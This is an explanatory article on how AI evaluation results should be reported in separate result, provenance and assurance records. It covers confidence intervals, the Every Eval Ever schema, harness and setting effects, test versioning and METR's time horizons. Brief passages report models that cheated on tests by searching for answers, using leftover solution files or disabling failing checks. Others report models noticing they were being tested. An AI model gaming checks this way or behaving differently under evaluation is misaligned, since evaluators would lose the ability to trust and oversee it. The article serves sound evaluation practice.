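# Layered reporting of AI evaluations: results, provenance and assurance

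## Why one evaluation score needs three kinds of record

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks used to measure something about an AI model, such as how well it answers graduate-level science questions or how often it goes along with dangerous requests. Developers publish evaluation scores when they release a model, buyers use the scores to choose between products, and governments use them to judge risk. An evaluation report usually mixes three kinds of information: what the model did on a stated test, which model took the test and how its developer made it, and who ran the test and why a reader should trust them. Layered reporting puts these in separate, linked records so that a reader can compare a score with one from another year or organisation.

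### The parts of an evaluation

The individual questions or problems in a test are its items. A harness is the software that sends the items to a model, collects the answers and computes the score. The grader marks the answers. It may be a rule that compares the model's chosen letter with an answer key, a program that runs the code the model has written, a person, or a second language model working from a marking scheme. In some tests the model works as an agent, which means it uses tools such as a web browser over many steps and chooses each step itself. The prompts, tools and control code that let it do so are its scaffold.

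People in the field use some of these words loosely. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, uses "evaluation" only for a single set of tasks. It notes that others call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity.

The word "model" is also ambiguous. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. A checkpoint is one saved state of those weights, and a single training project produces many. OpenEvals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook for people who build models, recommends testing intermediate checkpoints to see whether training is on track, then testing the final one for the release announcement. Most customers never handle the weights. They use the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version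 that the developer offers through the API. A product name alone doesn't identify a fixed version, because the weights behind it can change from one month to the next.

The evaluator is whoever runs the test: the model's developer in a first-party evaluation, or an outside organisation in a third-party one. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and new ways to probe a system, but they are in a weak position relative to the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Both kinds of evaluator have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means refining prompts and adjusting settings to bring out a model's full ability.

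### The same model name with two scores

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that its new model scored 68% on a 500-question test. Some months later, an outside evaluator reports 61% on the same test for a model of the same name. The developer counted 340 correct answers, 35 more than the evaluator's 305.

Gaps of this size are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results into one database and examined the 181 groups of scores that more than one organisation had reported. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

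Chance is the first explanation to consider for the gap, because a test samples from all the questions its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives an example in which a score of 83% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. With 500 questions the intervals are narrower. The usual approximation for a score *p* on *n* questions is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which puts the developer's result between about 64% and 72% and the evaluator's between about 57% and 65%. The post warns that overlapping ranges may leave no statistical ground for ranking two scores. These two overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between the scores is 7 ± 5.9 points, which excludes zero, and chance alone would produce a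 gap this wide only about one time in fifty. That calculation treats the two sets of questions as separate samples. If both parties used the same 500 questions, the choice of questions can't explain the gap, and chance is an even weaker explanation.

Different settings are a more likely explanation. The developer may have allowed the model to reason at length before answering, shown it worked examples, or used a harness that marks answers more leniently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which different harnesses gave the model LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The test itself may also have changed between the two runs, if its makers corrected the answer key or replaced some questions but kept the name.

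The two parties may also have tested different checkpoints, with the developer scoring its model shortly before release and the evaluator using whatever the API served months later. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, could have inflated the 68%. But if both parties had tested the same weights on the same leaked questions, both scores would have risen. Contamination therefore explains the gap only if something else also differed, for instance if the evaluator used reworded questions or a checkpoint from before the leak.

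Weaker access would put the outside evaluator at a disadvantage. A developer can switch off the safeguards that make a model decline certain requests, while an outsider using the public API may have to test with them on. Thirty-five refusals on questions the model could have answered, all marked wrong, would produce the entire gap. The last factor is interest in the outcome. A developer gains from a high score and could run the test five times and publish the best run. An outside evaluator might want a striking finding or good relations with the developer. These interests affect the score only through choices about what to run and what to publish, and readers can't see those choices from the published number.

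### Three questions, three records

These explanations call for different evidence, and the evidence falls under three questions.

The result record describes what happened on the test. It lists the test and its version, the settings, the harness and grader, the number of questions and the score. Comparing two result records is enough to check whether a difference in scores could be due to chance, different settings or a changed test.

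The provenance record identifies the checkpoint or snapshot that was tested and traces its lineage, meaning the chain of datasets and parent models from which the developer made it. A reader who suspects that a different checkpoint was tested, or that the training data was contaminated, has to check this record.

Readers can use the assurance record to judge whether to trust the evaluator. It names the evaluator and describes their access, time, funding and interests, along with any review by others. It would show, for example, if the evaluator had restricted access or a stake in the outcome.

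Some fields seem to belong in two records. A workable rule is to ask what else would change if the field changed. If the same model would give different answers, or get different marks for them, the field goes in the result record. If a different model would have taken the test, it goes in the provenance record. If the model and score would stay the same and only a reader's confidence would change, it goes in the assurance record.

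Under this rule, whether safeguards were on during the run goes in the result record, because it affects the answers. If the evaluator had no permission to turn them off, that is a fact about access and goes under assurance. Similarly, a cap on how much text the model may produce per question is a setting and goes in the result record, while the evaluator's overall budget goes under assurance. If a language model serves as grader, its version goes in the result record, since a different grader could give different marks. The contents of the training data belong to provenance, but if the evaluator checked for contamination by leaked questions, the outcome of that check is an observation and goes with the results. The rule cannot settle cases where nobody outside the company can see the difference. NAAIMES points out that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially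 different capabilities, for example because one of them stores the weights at lower precision. An outside evaluator can record which provider it used as part of the result, and should mark the exact weights as unknown in the provenance record.

### Why the records should be separate

The main reason is that the three kinds of information change differently over time. A result is fixed once it has been measured. The developer's model answered 340 questions correctly on a certain day under certain settings, and later findings don't alter that. Batzner and colleagues built their database on this principle, so an accepted record never changes, and errors lead to an explicit correction or retraction beside it.

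Provenance, by contrast, has to stay open to correction. Suppose the developer in the invented case admits in June that the 68% came from a checkpoint two weeks older than the one it released. The count of right answers is still correct, but it describes a different model, which changes how relevant the score is to anyone using the released product. If the score and model name are in one block of text, the developer must either rewrite a finished result or leave a false statement in place.

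Assurance can grow for years. A university group might repeat the test in September and get 67%, or an auditor might inspect the developer's logs. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's evaluations and add methodological independence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) borrows from the Common Criteria, an older scheme for certifying computer security, the idea that increasingly rigorous and independent evidence can support the same claim.

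When the records are mixed, readers can also mistake a judgement about the tester for a judgement about the model. In the rating scheme of *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the lowest of four grades means that the assessors had inadequate access to evaluate the system, so a system with that grade might still be excellent. Conversely, a narrow confidence interval does not show that a developer reported its results honestly, because the developer could publish only its best run out of five and attach a correct interval to it.

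Keeping three separate records could scatter information further, and three forms take longer to fill in than one. Reuel and colleagues trace much of the present confusion to scattered information, with scores on leaderboards, settings in papers and model details on company blogs, and they propose a single unified view. Readers should see the information in one place, but evaluators can still store and edit it separately, because software can display separate records on one page. EvalEval, the coalition behind *Evaluation Cards*, already does something similar with competing scores. Where a developer and an outsider have both reported on a model, EvalEval's site shows both rows and never merges them, so the 68% and the 61% would both stay visible. Separate records would still mean more work for evaluators, and whether they will accept it is an open question.

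### From datasheets to evaluation standards

AI documentation first covered datasets and models, and covered evaluations only much later. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) traces this history. Datasheets for datasets, a set of questions about how a dataset was made, appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2021. Data statements, for collections of text, also appeared in 2018. Model cards followed in 2019 as short descriptions of a trained model, its intended uses and its performance across groups of people. In the same year, FactSheets applied the idea to commercial AI services. System cards, which cover a whole system, including its training data and the setting in which it is used, came in 2022.

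All of these formats gave little detail about the evaluation itself. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to what each format documents. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a FactSheet describes a service that may combine several models. A model card has room for scores, but the original template does not require its author to link each score to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric.

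Several publications addressed the missing part in 2025 and 2026. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for reporting the context of an evaluation, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) set a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft guide to choosing and running benchmarks and to analysing and reporting the results. The NAAIMES guidance followed in July. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from AISI, the network's British member, presents the guidance as the network's first such document and a complement to the NIST draft.

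The table shows how seven of these efforts map onto the three records. *EvalCards* and *Evaluation Cards* are separate projects despite their names.

| Standard or guidance | Result record | Provenance record | Assurance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner and colleagues | Full: settings, metrics, optional item-level answers | Model name and how the evaluator reached it | Source of the score; evaluator's relation to the developer |
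| *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues | Full: run data joined to a description of the benchmark | Release date, size, availability of weights | First-party or third-party; divergence between parties |
| *EvalCards*, Dhar and colleagues | Benchmark, metric, prompting, score | Little beyond the model's name | Space for outside risk assessments; a route for challenges |
| *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes and colleagues | The design of the test, not a particular run | None for the tested model | Makers of the test |
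| *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues | Scope and method in outline | Little | Full: evaluator, access, resources, integrity, review |
| *Best Practice*, NAAIMES | Full: protocol, settings, logs, uncertainty | Model version and provider | Little |
| Canadian guidance, ISED | Method, settings, uncertainty | Model or system version | Conflicts of interest |

None of these sources sets out the full three-part division, which is assembled from several standards. They offer the least material for provenance, the middle column, where most entries give only a name or a version. The Canadian guidance touches on all three records, but as items in one list of disclosures. *Beyond Training* (2026) comes close by defining an evaluation report as a record of the model, the test, the result, and the fact that the test took place as described. That last element is assurance, and in practice it depends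 on the vendor's word, because none of the three commercial evaluation services the paper examined, from Amazon, OpenAI and Google, cryptographically signed its results.

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) divides the material differently, into a sequence that runs from evidence to claim to proof to a decision on whether to release an agent. This scheme is stricter than the three records about what evidence can establish. Even if every language model on a panel reports a violation, for example, that does not count as proof of one. But the scheme keeps provenance in the same record as the findings, so a later correction to the model's identity would require a new record of the whole evaluation.

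Readers moving between these documents will also find "provenance" used in different senses. Reuel and colleagues use it to describe who reported a score, while Bordes and colleagues use it to describe who created the test. Here it refers only to the tested model and its origins, and who reported the score is part of assurance.

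## What the record of a result must contain

A result record should let someone outside the original team rerun the test, or at least see which missing detail prevents it. Every Eval Ever, the schema behind Batzner and colleagues' database, has fields for nearly all the necessary details and is the main example here.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

A schema is a fixed list of fields with rules about what each may contain. Under this one, a file describes one run of one model in a format that software can read. Batzner and colleagues collected structured feedback on the design from about 40 researchers and looser comments from about 110. They admitted a field if an existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and other evaluators were likely to have the information in future. The fields fall into five blocks:

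- **Source:** who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a leaderboard or paper.
- **Model:** the model's name and developer, and the platform or software that served it.
- **Configuration:** the settings that governed the model's output, such as the limit on its length.
- **Results:** one entry per score, with the dataset, the definition of the metric and any estimate of uncertainty.
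- **Per-item data:** an optional companion file with a line for every question.

The harness's name and version have their own field. Most of the source block belongs in the assurance record, the model's name belongs in the provenance record, and everything else, including the serving platform, belongs in the result record.

A file must identify the source, the harness, the model and at least one score, but most other fields are optional, including the temperature, the prompt and even the date of the run. Batzner and colleagues made them optional so that the database could include older results whose details nobody recorded. If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it blank instead of entering the software's default, which a reader could mistake for the setting used in the run. The automatic checks cover required fields and data types, so a file can pass them and still contain too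 little information for a fair comparison. An evaluator with a new result should fill in the optional fields too.

Each run also gets a random identifier rather than one computed from its settings, because two runs with the same recorded settings may differ in something that nobody recorded, and a computed identifier would merge them. The drawback is that duplicates accumulate and analysts have to sort them out later.

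The companion file contains most of the information useful for diagnosing a result. Each line holds the question, the reference answer, the model's output, the answer the software extracted from that output, the score and any error. For an agent, the line holds the full sequence of messages and tool calls. A line may also include a hash, a short code computed from the question and reference answer, which lets two evaluators match their questions even if they numbered them differently.

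Batzner and colleagues used files like these to find out why reruns disagree. They ran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a widely used harness, and compared the scores with HELM's official ones question by question. On one test, the two runs had no questions in common because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same recipe selected different examples. On another, the official outputs of a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly above zero. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with random variation in the outputs. Averages alone would not have shown whether the cause was a changed test, a broken server or noise. Even the item-level data were not always enough to establish the cause when details of the serving software were missing.

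Few evaluators will fill in such files by hand, so the project supplies converters for logs from the HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI harnesses. Conversion takes some judgement, since one harness may keep in one file what another spreads across four. It can also introduce errors. If a log from lm-eval-harness has no numeric score for a question, the converter enters a zero and marks the answer wrong. A converted record should therefore name the converter and its version, and the evaluator should keep the original log.

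### Which test, which metric, how many attempts

The name of a test is rarely enough to identify the questions. Reuel and colleagues replace it with a path of five levels. The first is the family, a group of related benchmarks. The second is the composite, a collection that presents several benchmarks together, though some benchmarks don't belong to a composite. The third is the benchmark itself, which has its own dataset and scoring method. The fourth is the split, a subcategory of the questions, and the fifth is the metric, the rule that produces the number.

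Their example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The full path is the MATH family, the composite of Artificial Analysis (an independent testing company), the benchmark MATH-500, the split "advanced-math" and the metric accuracy. So the score is for a smaller benchmark within the family. A reader who compared it with another model's score on all of MATH would be comparing results on different sets of questions.

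The path has no level for the version of the test, so the record needs a separate field for it. NAAIMES recommends numbers such as v1.0.0, in which the first digit changes with the design, the second with additions or adjustments and the third with bug fixes. Evaluators who alter a test should also describe the alteration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites OpenAI's report on o3, for which the company changed ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, from multiple-choice to open-ended to make it harder and more realistic. A score on that version isn't comparable with scores on the original.

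The metric needs a definition as well as a name. Every Eval Ever has fields for the metric's range and for whether lower is better, because 0.31 would be a good score on a test of toxic output but a poor one on many coding tests. Evaluators can also calculate a metric of the same name differently. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, is exp(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction loss on the text and *N* is the text's length. Some evaluators count the length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues obtained 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word from the same total loss.

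The record must also give the number of attempts and the rule for combining them, because the score depends on both. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and the evaluator lets it try five times. The mean score over many such trials is 30%. Under pass@5, which counts the problem as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds, the chance of credit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A rule that requires at least three successes out of five gives 16%. All three measures are legitimate. The mean measures typical performance, pass@5 measures what the model can reach with retries, and the three-success rule measures consistency.

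### Why settings belong to the result

In November 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures from the test's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

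ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the two setups in an account of the previous model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The foundation ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

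| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard (rounded) | Cost, adapted (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

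Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by barely three in the adapted one, so no fixed correction can convert a score from one setup to the other. More effort did not reliably raise the score, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the standard harness, the highest effort setting also cost the least.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% in its opening paragraph. Whether that is the fair number to lead with depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted harness to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. It now publishes both results, with labels.

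The choice of settings can reverse a ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, far behind the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two extra settings. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that are open to every API customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. He said that using different settings for different developers might compromise parity but was acceptable if evaluators clearly reported the settings and the cost. A result record can include both without deciding which setup is fairer.

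Scaffolds have equally irregular effects. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research. In the results that Batzner and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% compared with 42.2% with Claude Code. On a different agent test, two scaffolds running GPT-5.4 tied at 45.1%, but one cost about $0.70 per task and the other $1.00. The record of an agent's result should therefore list the scaffold and its version, the tools, the limits on steps and tokens, and the cost.

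Simple question-and-answer tests need fewer settings recorded, but the record must include the full prompt template, with any worked examples, and the sampling settings. The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. NAAIMES warns that the same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, partly because providers process many customers' requests in batches. The guidance also calls for evaluators to document the provider, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on, and to justify their choice about safeguards.

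### Harness, grader, exclusions and date

Harnesses change between releases, so the record should give the version number and preferably the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports differences of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical tests.

If a language model did the grading, readers need its version, its instructions and some evidence that it grades well. ISED recommends disclosing how far people audited the automatic marks, since a model that counts refusals, for example, may consistently count too many or too few. Evaluators usually check the grader by having people mark a sample of the same answers, then report how often the two agree. The evaluator should also keep the grader's logs, because a later dispute may depend on how it handled particular answers.

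Exclusions change the denominator of a score. If 20 of the outside evaluator's 500 requests in the invented case had timed out, 305 correct answers would give a score of 63.5% with the timeouts left out, or 61% with them counted as wrong. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator chose it before seeing the scores. Refusals and answers cut off at the length limit need separate counts because they have different causes. Cases of cheating also need their own count. NAAIMES lists models that searched online for the answers, found solution files left in the test environment or disabled the checks they were failing. An evaluator who finds such cases has to decide whether to fail, rerun or drop them, and the record should give the decision and the number affected.

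A record needs the date of the run and the date the record was created. Every Eval Ever requires only the second, which is understandable for scores copied from old leaderboards but too lax for new scores. The run date helps establish which model an API was serving, and it can affect which answers are marked correct. For example, ISED notes that the correct answer to a question about Canada's current prime minister changes over time.

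### What the checklists and guidance ask for

The most specific requirements concern tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has six groups of criteria, and its developers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

1. **Threat relevance.** The report explains which capability and which threat the test addresses, what score would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and what a sample question and response look like.
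2. **Construction and grading.** It gives the number and type of questions, and describes how the developers made the marking criteria and checked their quality. If people graded the answers, it describes them, their procedure and how often they agreed. If a model did, it identifies the model and any changes to it, describes the process, and states whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other automatic graders.
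3. **Elicitation.** It specifies the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the techniques for drawing out the model's ability.
4. **Performance.** It reports representative statistics such as the mean, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under altered conditions.
5. **Baseline.** It describes the people who took the same test, how the evaluators recruited and motivated them, and how they scored. A report without a human baseline has to justify the omission and offer another point of comparison.
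6. **Interpretation.** It connects the results to a conclusion about risk and identifies what evidence would overturn that conclusion. It also includes predictions about near-term performance, the time allowed for interpretation before release and any notable disagreements.

Groups two, four and five consist almost entirely of result information. The exact model version in group three belongs to provenance, and the time allowed for interpretation in group six belongs to assurance. Conclusions about risk are better kept outside the result record, since experts may revise them while the score stays the same. STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a poorly designed test could meet every criterion if its report described it fully.

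Guidance for ordinary benchmarks is less settled. NIST took comments on its January draft, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. It had apparently not issued a final version by early December, and the NAAIMES guidance of July still links to the draft. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a public comment on the draft, argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. That would strengthen the case for recording several attempts per question, because a single attempt can't show how consistently a model succeeds.

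NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep the model's full inputs and outputs and the grader's logs, together with the model version, provider, code commit, prompt templates and scoring configuration. It also advises them to tag each log by purpose, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for the final one. Agent evaluations are formally outside its scope, although it considers many of its practices applicable to them. It does not say which items an evaluator with little money should prioritize, which is a serious omission for small evaluators. The per-question file is a reasonable first choice, since evaluators can recompute many other figures from it.

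### Elicitation effort and signs that the model recognised the test

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluator used a poor prompt. To help readers judge which, NAAIMES recommends documenting every change to the prompt or settings, including discarded versions, along with the reason for each change and its effect on the results. If four prompts produced nearly the same score, a fifth would probably not have changed it much, but if their scores ranged over 20 points, the final score depends heavily on the prompt and a better one may still exist.

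The evaluator has to make these changes using different questions from those that produce the final score. Otherwise the prompt becomes fitted to quirks of the scored questions, and the result overstates how well the model would do on new ones. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions and then, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70–80% of the test and scoring the remaining 20–30%. On a test of 500 questions, this would leave only 100 to 150 for the final score, and the margin of error on a 61% result would grow from about 4 percentage points to between 8 and 10. Where separate practice questions exist, the evaluator can tune on those and keep the whole test for scoring.

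The record should also state the aim of the tuning. An evaluator looking for the most a model can do will tune harder than one estimating what an ordinary customer would get, and their scores measure different things.

Models sometimes remark in their reasoning that they are probably taking a test, and they may behave differently as a result. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can use a second language model to search transcripts for such remarks, after checking its judgements against human labels on a sample. The record should then give the number of transcripts searched, the search method and the number of remarks found.

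Even a careful count of a model's remarks about being tested is weak evidence of how often it recognised the test. NAAIMES cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that nobody yet has an established way to measure unspoken recognition. Outside evaluators often can't see the model's full reasoning, and should then record "not visible" rather than zero, which would imply that they had looked. Comparing scores on questions with and without such remarks doesn't show whether recognition affected the results, because the questions that look most like a test may also be unusually easy or hard. Rerunning the questions with the obvious cues removed would be more informative.

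### The confidence interval for one score

A confidence interval for a test score assumes that the questions are a random sample from a large pool. Let π be the share of the pool that the model would answer correctly. Each question then scores 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, with variance π(1 − π). The average score on *n* independent questions has variance π(1 − π)/*n*. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the observed score *p* typically falls from π. When *n* is large, *p* lies within 1.96 standard errors of π about 95% of the time.

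The formula contains π, which nobody knows. The usual approximation substitutes *p*, and for 83 correct answers out of 100 it gives a range from 76% to 90%. The range that ISED gives, 74% to 89%, matches a more careful method, the Wilson interval. It keeps π in the standard error and finds every value of π for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors:

(*p* − π)² ≤ *z*² π(1 − π)/*n*, with *z* = 1.96

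The limits are the two solutions of a quadratic equation:

π = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.83 and *n* = 100, the centre of the range is 0.818 and the half-width is 0.073. The Wilson method pulls the centre towards one half, so the range is not symmetrical around 83%. This matters most for extreme scores. For 100 correct answers out of 100, the usual approximation gives a margin of zero, which would mean the model never fails, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. For the evaluator's 305 out of 500, the two methods agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

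Repeated attempts at the same questions reduce the margin of error less than the same number of new questions would. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same question. With *n* questions and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the overall score is (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*, so more attempts reduce only the second term. An evaluator who ran the 500 questions five times and treated the 2,500 answers as independent would report a margin of 1.9 points. If the model succeeds on nearly the same questions in every run, the real margin is still close to 4.3 points.

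The interval doesn't account for systematic errors. A grader that wrongly rejects ten correct answers lowers the score by two points in every rerun without widening the interval. A bad prompt or leaked questions also bias the score without widening the interval. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent and representative. Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten about different passages, and the interval doesn't measure how closely the test resembles the work a buyer has in mind.

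In its report AI 800-3, NIST used generalized linear mixed models to analyze the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation. NIST found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They can't detect an error that affects every run alike, so a record should give the uncertainty interval and state what it covers.

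### The outside evaluator's record

In the invented case, the outside evaluator's complete result record might look like this. The details are as hypothetical as the score.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | The 500-question test, version 1.0.0; all questions; no composite; hash of the question file attached |
| Metric | Accuracy: share of questions answered correctly, from 0 to 1, higher is better |
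| Score | 305 of 500, or 61.0% |
| Uncertainty | 95% Wilson interval, 56.7% to 65.2%; covers the sampling of questions and answers, not errors in grading or setup |
| Attempts | One per question |
| Prompt | Template attached; no worked examples |
| Sampling | Temperature fixed by the provider; value unknown |
| Reasoning and length | Medium effort; limit of 16,000 tokens per question, including reasoning |
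| Tools and scaffold | None |
| Serving and safeguards | Developer's public API; safeguards on, as for any customer |
| Harness | Open-source harness, version 2.3.1; commit attached |
| Grader | Language model, dated version and instructions attached; agreed with human markers on 97 of 100 sampled answers |
| Exclusions | None; 6 requests timed out and succeeded on a second try |
| Refusals and cut-off answers | 14 refusals and 9 answers cut off at the limit, all marked wrong |
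| Elicitation | Aim: typical use. Four prompts tried on 40 separate practice questions, with scores from 50% to 60%; best prompt used |
| Signs of test recognition | None in the visible answers; reasoning not visible |
| Dates | Run on May 11–12, 2026; record created on May 14 |
| Per-item file | 500 rows; checksum attached |
| Model tested | Link to the provenance record |

The evaluator marked the temperature as unknown because the provider doesn't publish it. The counts of refusals and cut-off answers can help explain why the developer reported a higher score, 68%. If the model would have answered all 23 of those questions correctly without safeguards or a length limit, it would have scored 328 out of 500, or 65.6%. Those two settings could explain up to 4.6 points of the seven-point gap, and the rest would need another cause.

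## Comparing scores across test versions and organisations

The outside evaluator in the invented case used version 1.0.0 of the 500-question test. If the developer used version 1.1.0, whether its 68% is comparable with the evaluator's 61% depends on what the test's makers changed between versions. A good numbering scheme lets a reader tell whether the scores are comparable.

### What counts as a new version

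Test makers add and reword questions, correct answer keys, replace graders, update the official harness and change time limits. They also move tests to new environments (the files, software and websites a model can reach while it works). Each of these can change a score even if the model stays the same.

NAAIMES's three-digit scheme goes by the size of the change and puts bug fixes in the last digit. Size is a poor guide to comparability, because a one-line fix to the code that extracts answers can move every score. A more useful rule keeps the three digits but sets them by what an evaluator would have to do to make old scores comparable with new ones:

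| Digit that goes up | What changed | What old scores need | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (1.0.0 to 1.0.1) | Nothing that can affect a score | Nothing | Clearer documentation, faster code |
| Second (1.0.0 to 1.1.0) | How the test marks or counts answers | Recalculation from stored answers | Corrected answer key, deleted question, new grader |
| First (1.0.0 to 2.0.0) | What the model sees or may do | A new run | New or reworded questions, longer time limit, different tools or environment |

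Test makers can check a third-digit release by marking stored answers with both the old code and the new, which should give identical marks. After a second-digit release, evaluators have to re-mark the answers of every older model they want to compare. A harness update raises the second digit if it changes how the software extracts answers, and the first if it changes the prompts. A shorter time limit is a borderline case. If the logs show when each answer arrived and the model didn't know the limit, an evaluator can work out what the model would have scored under the shorter one.

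Evaluators can recalculate a score with a corrected key only if they kept the model's answers. If they didn't, the correction prevents comparison with earlier scores just as a new set of questions would. Correcting ten answers in the key to the 500-question test could raise or lower a score by up to two points, and without the per-item file nobody could tell which way the developer's score had moved.

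### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has revised its well-known time-horizon measurement several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR estimates how long people take on a set of mostly software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

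METR (2026) released a revised version, TH1.1, in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own harness, Vivaria, with Inspect. The estimates for seven models, in minutes, moved unevenly:

| Model | Old version | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
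| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress now looked faster. The doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations use slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new set better overall. The additional long tasks narrowed the estimates for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

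To measure how much of the change came from the harness, METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses and compared their success task by task. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. Moving to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's estimate from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78. METR still attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

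In March the numbers changed again, without any change to the tasks. In a further post, METR (2026) attributes this to a mistake in the analysis's regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme curves. Fixing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR listed the correction in a dated change log but kept the label TH1.1, so a TH1.1 figure from February can differ from one from April for the same model and runs. Under the rule above, TH1.1 would have been version 2.0.0, because the models had to be run again, and the March correction would have made it 2.1.0.

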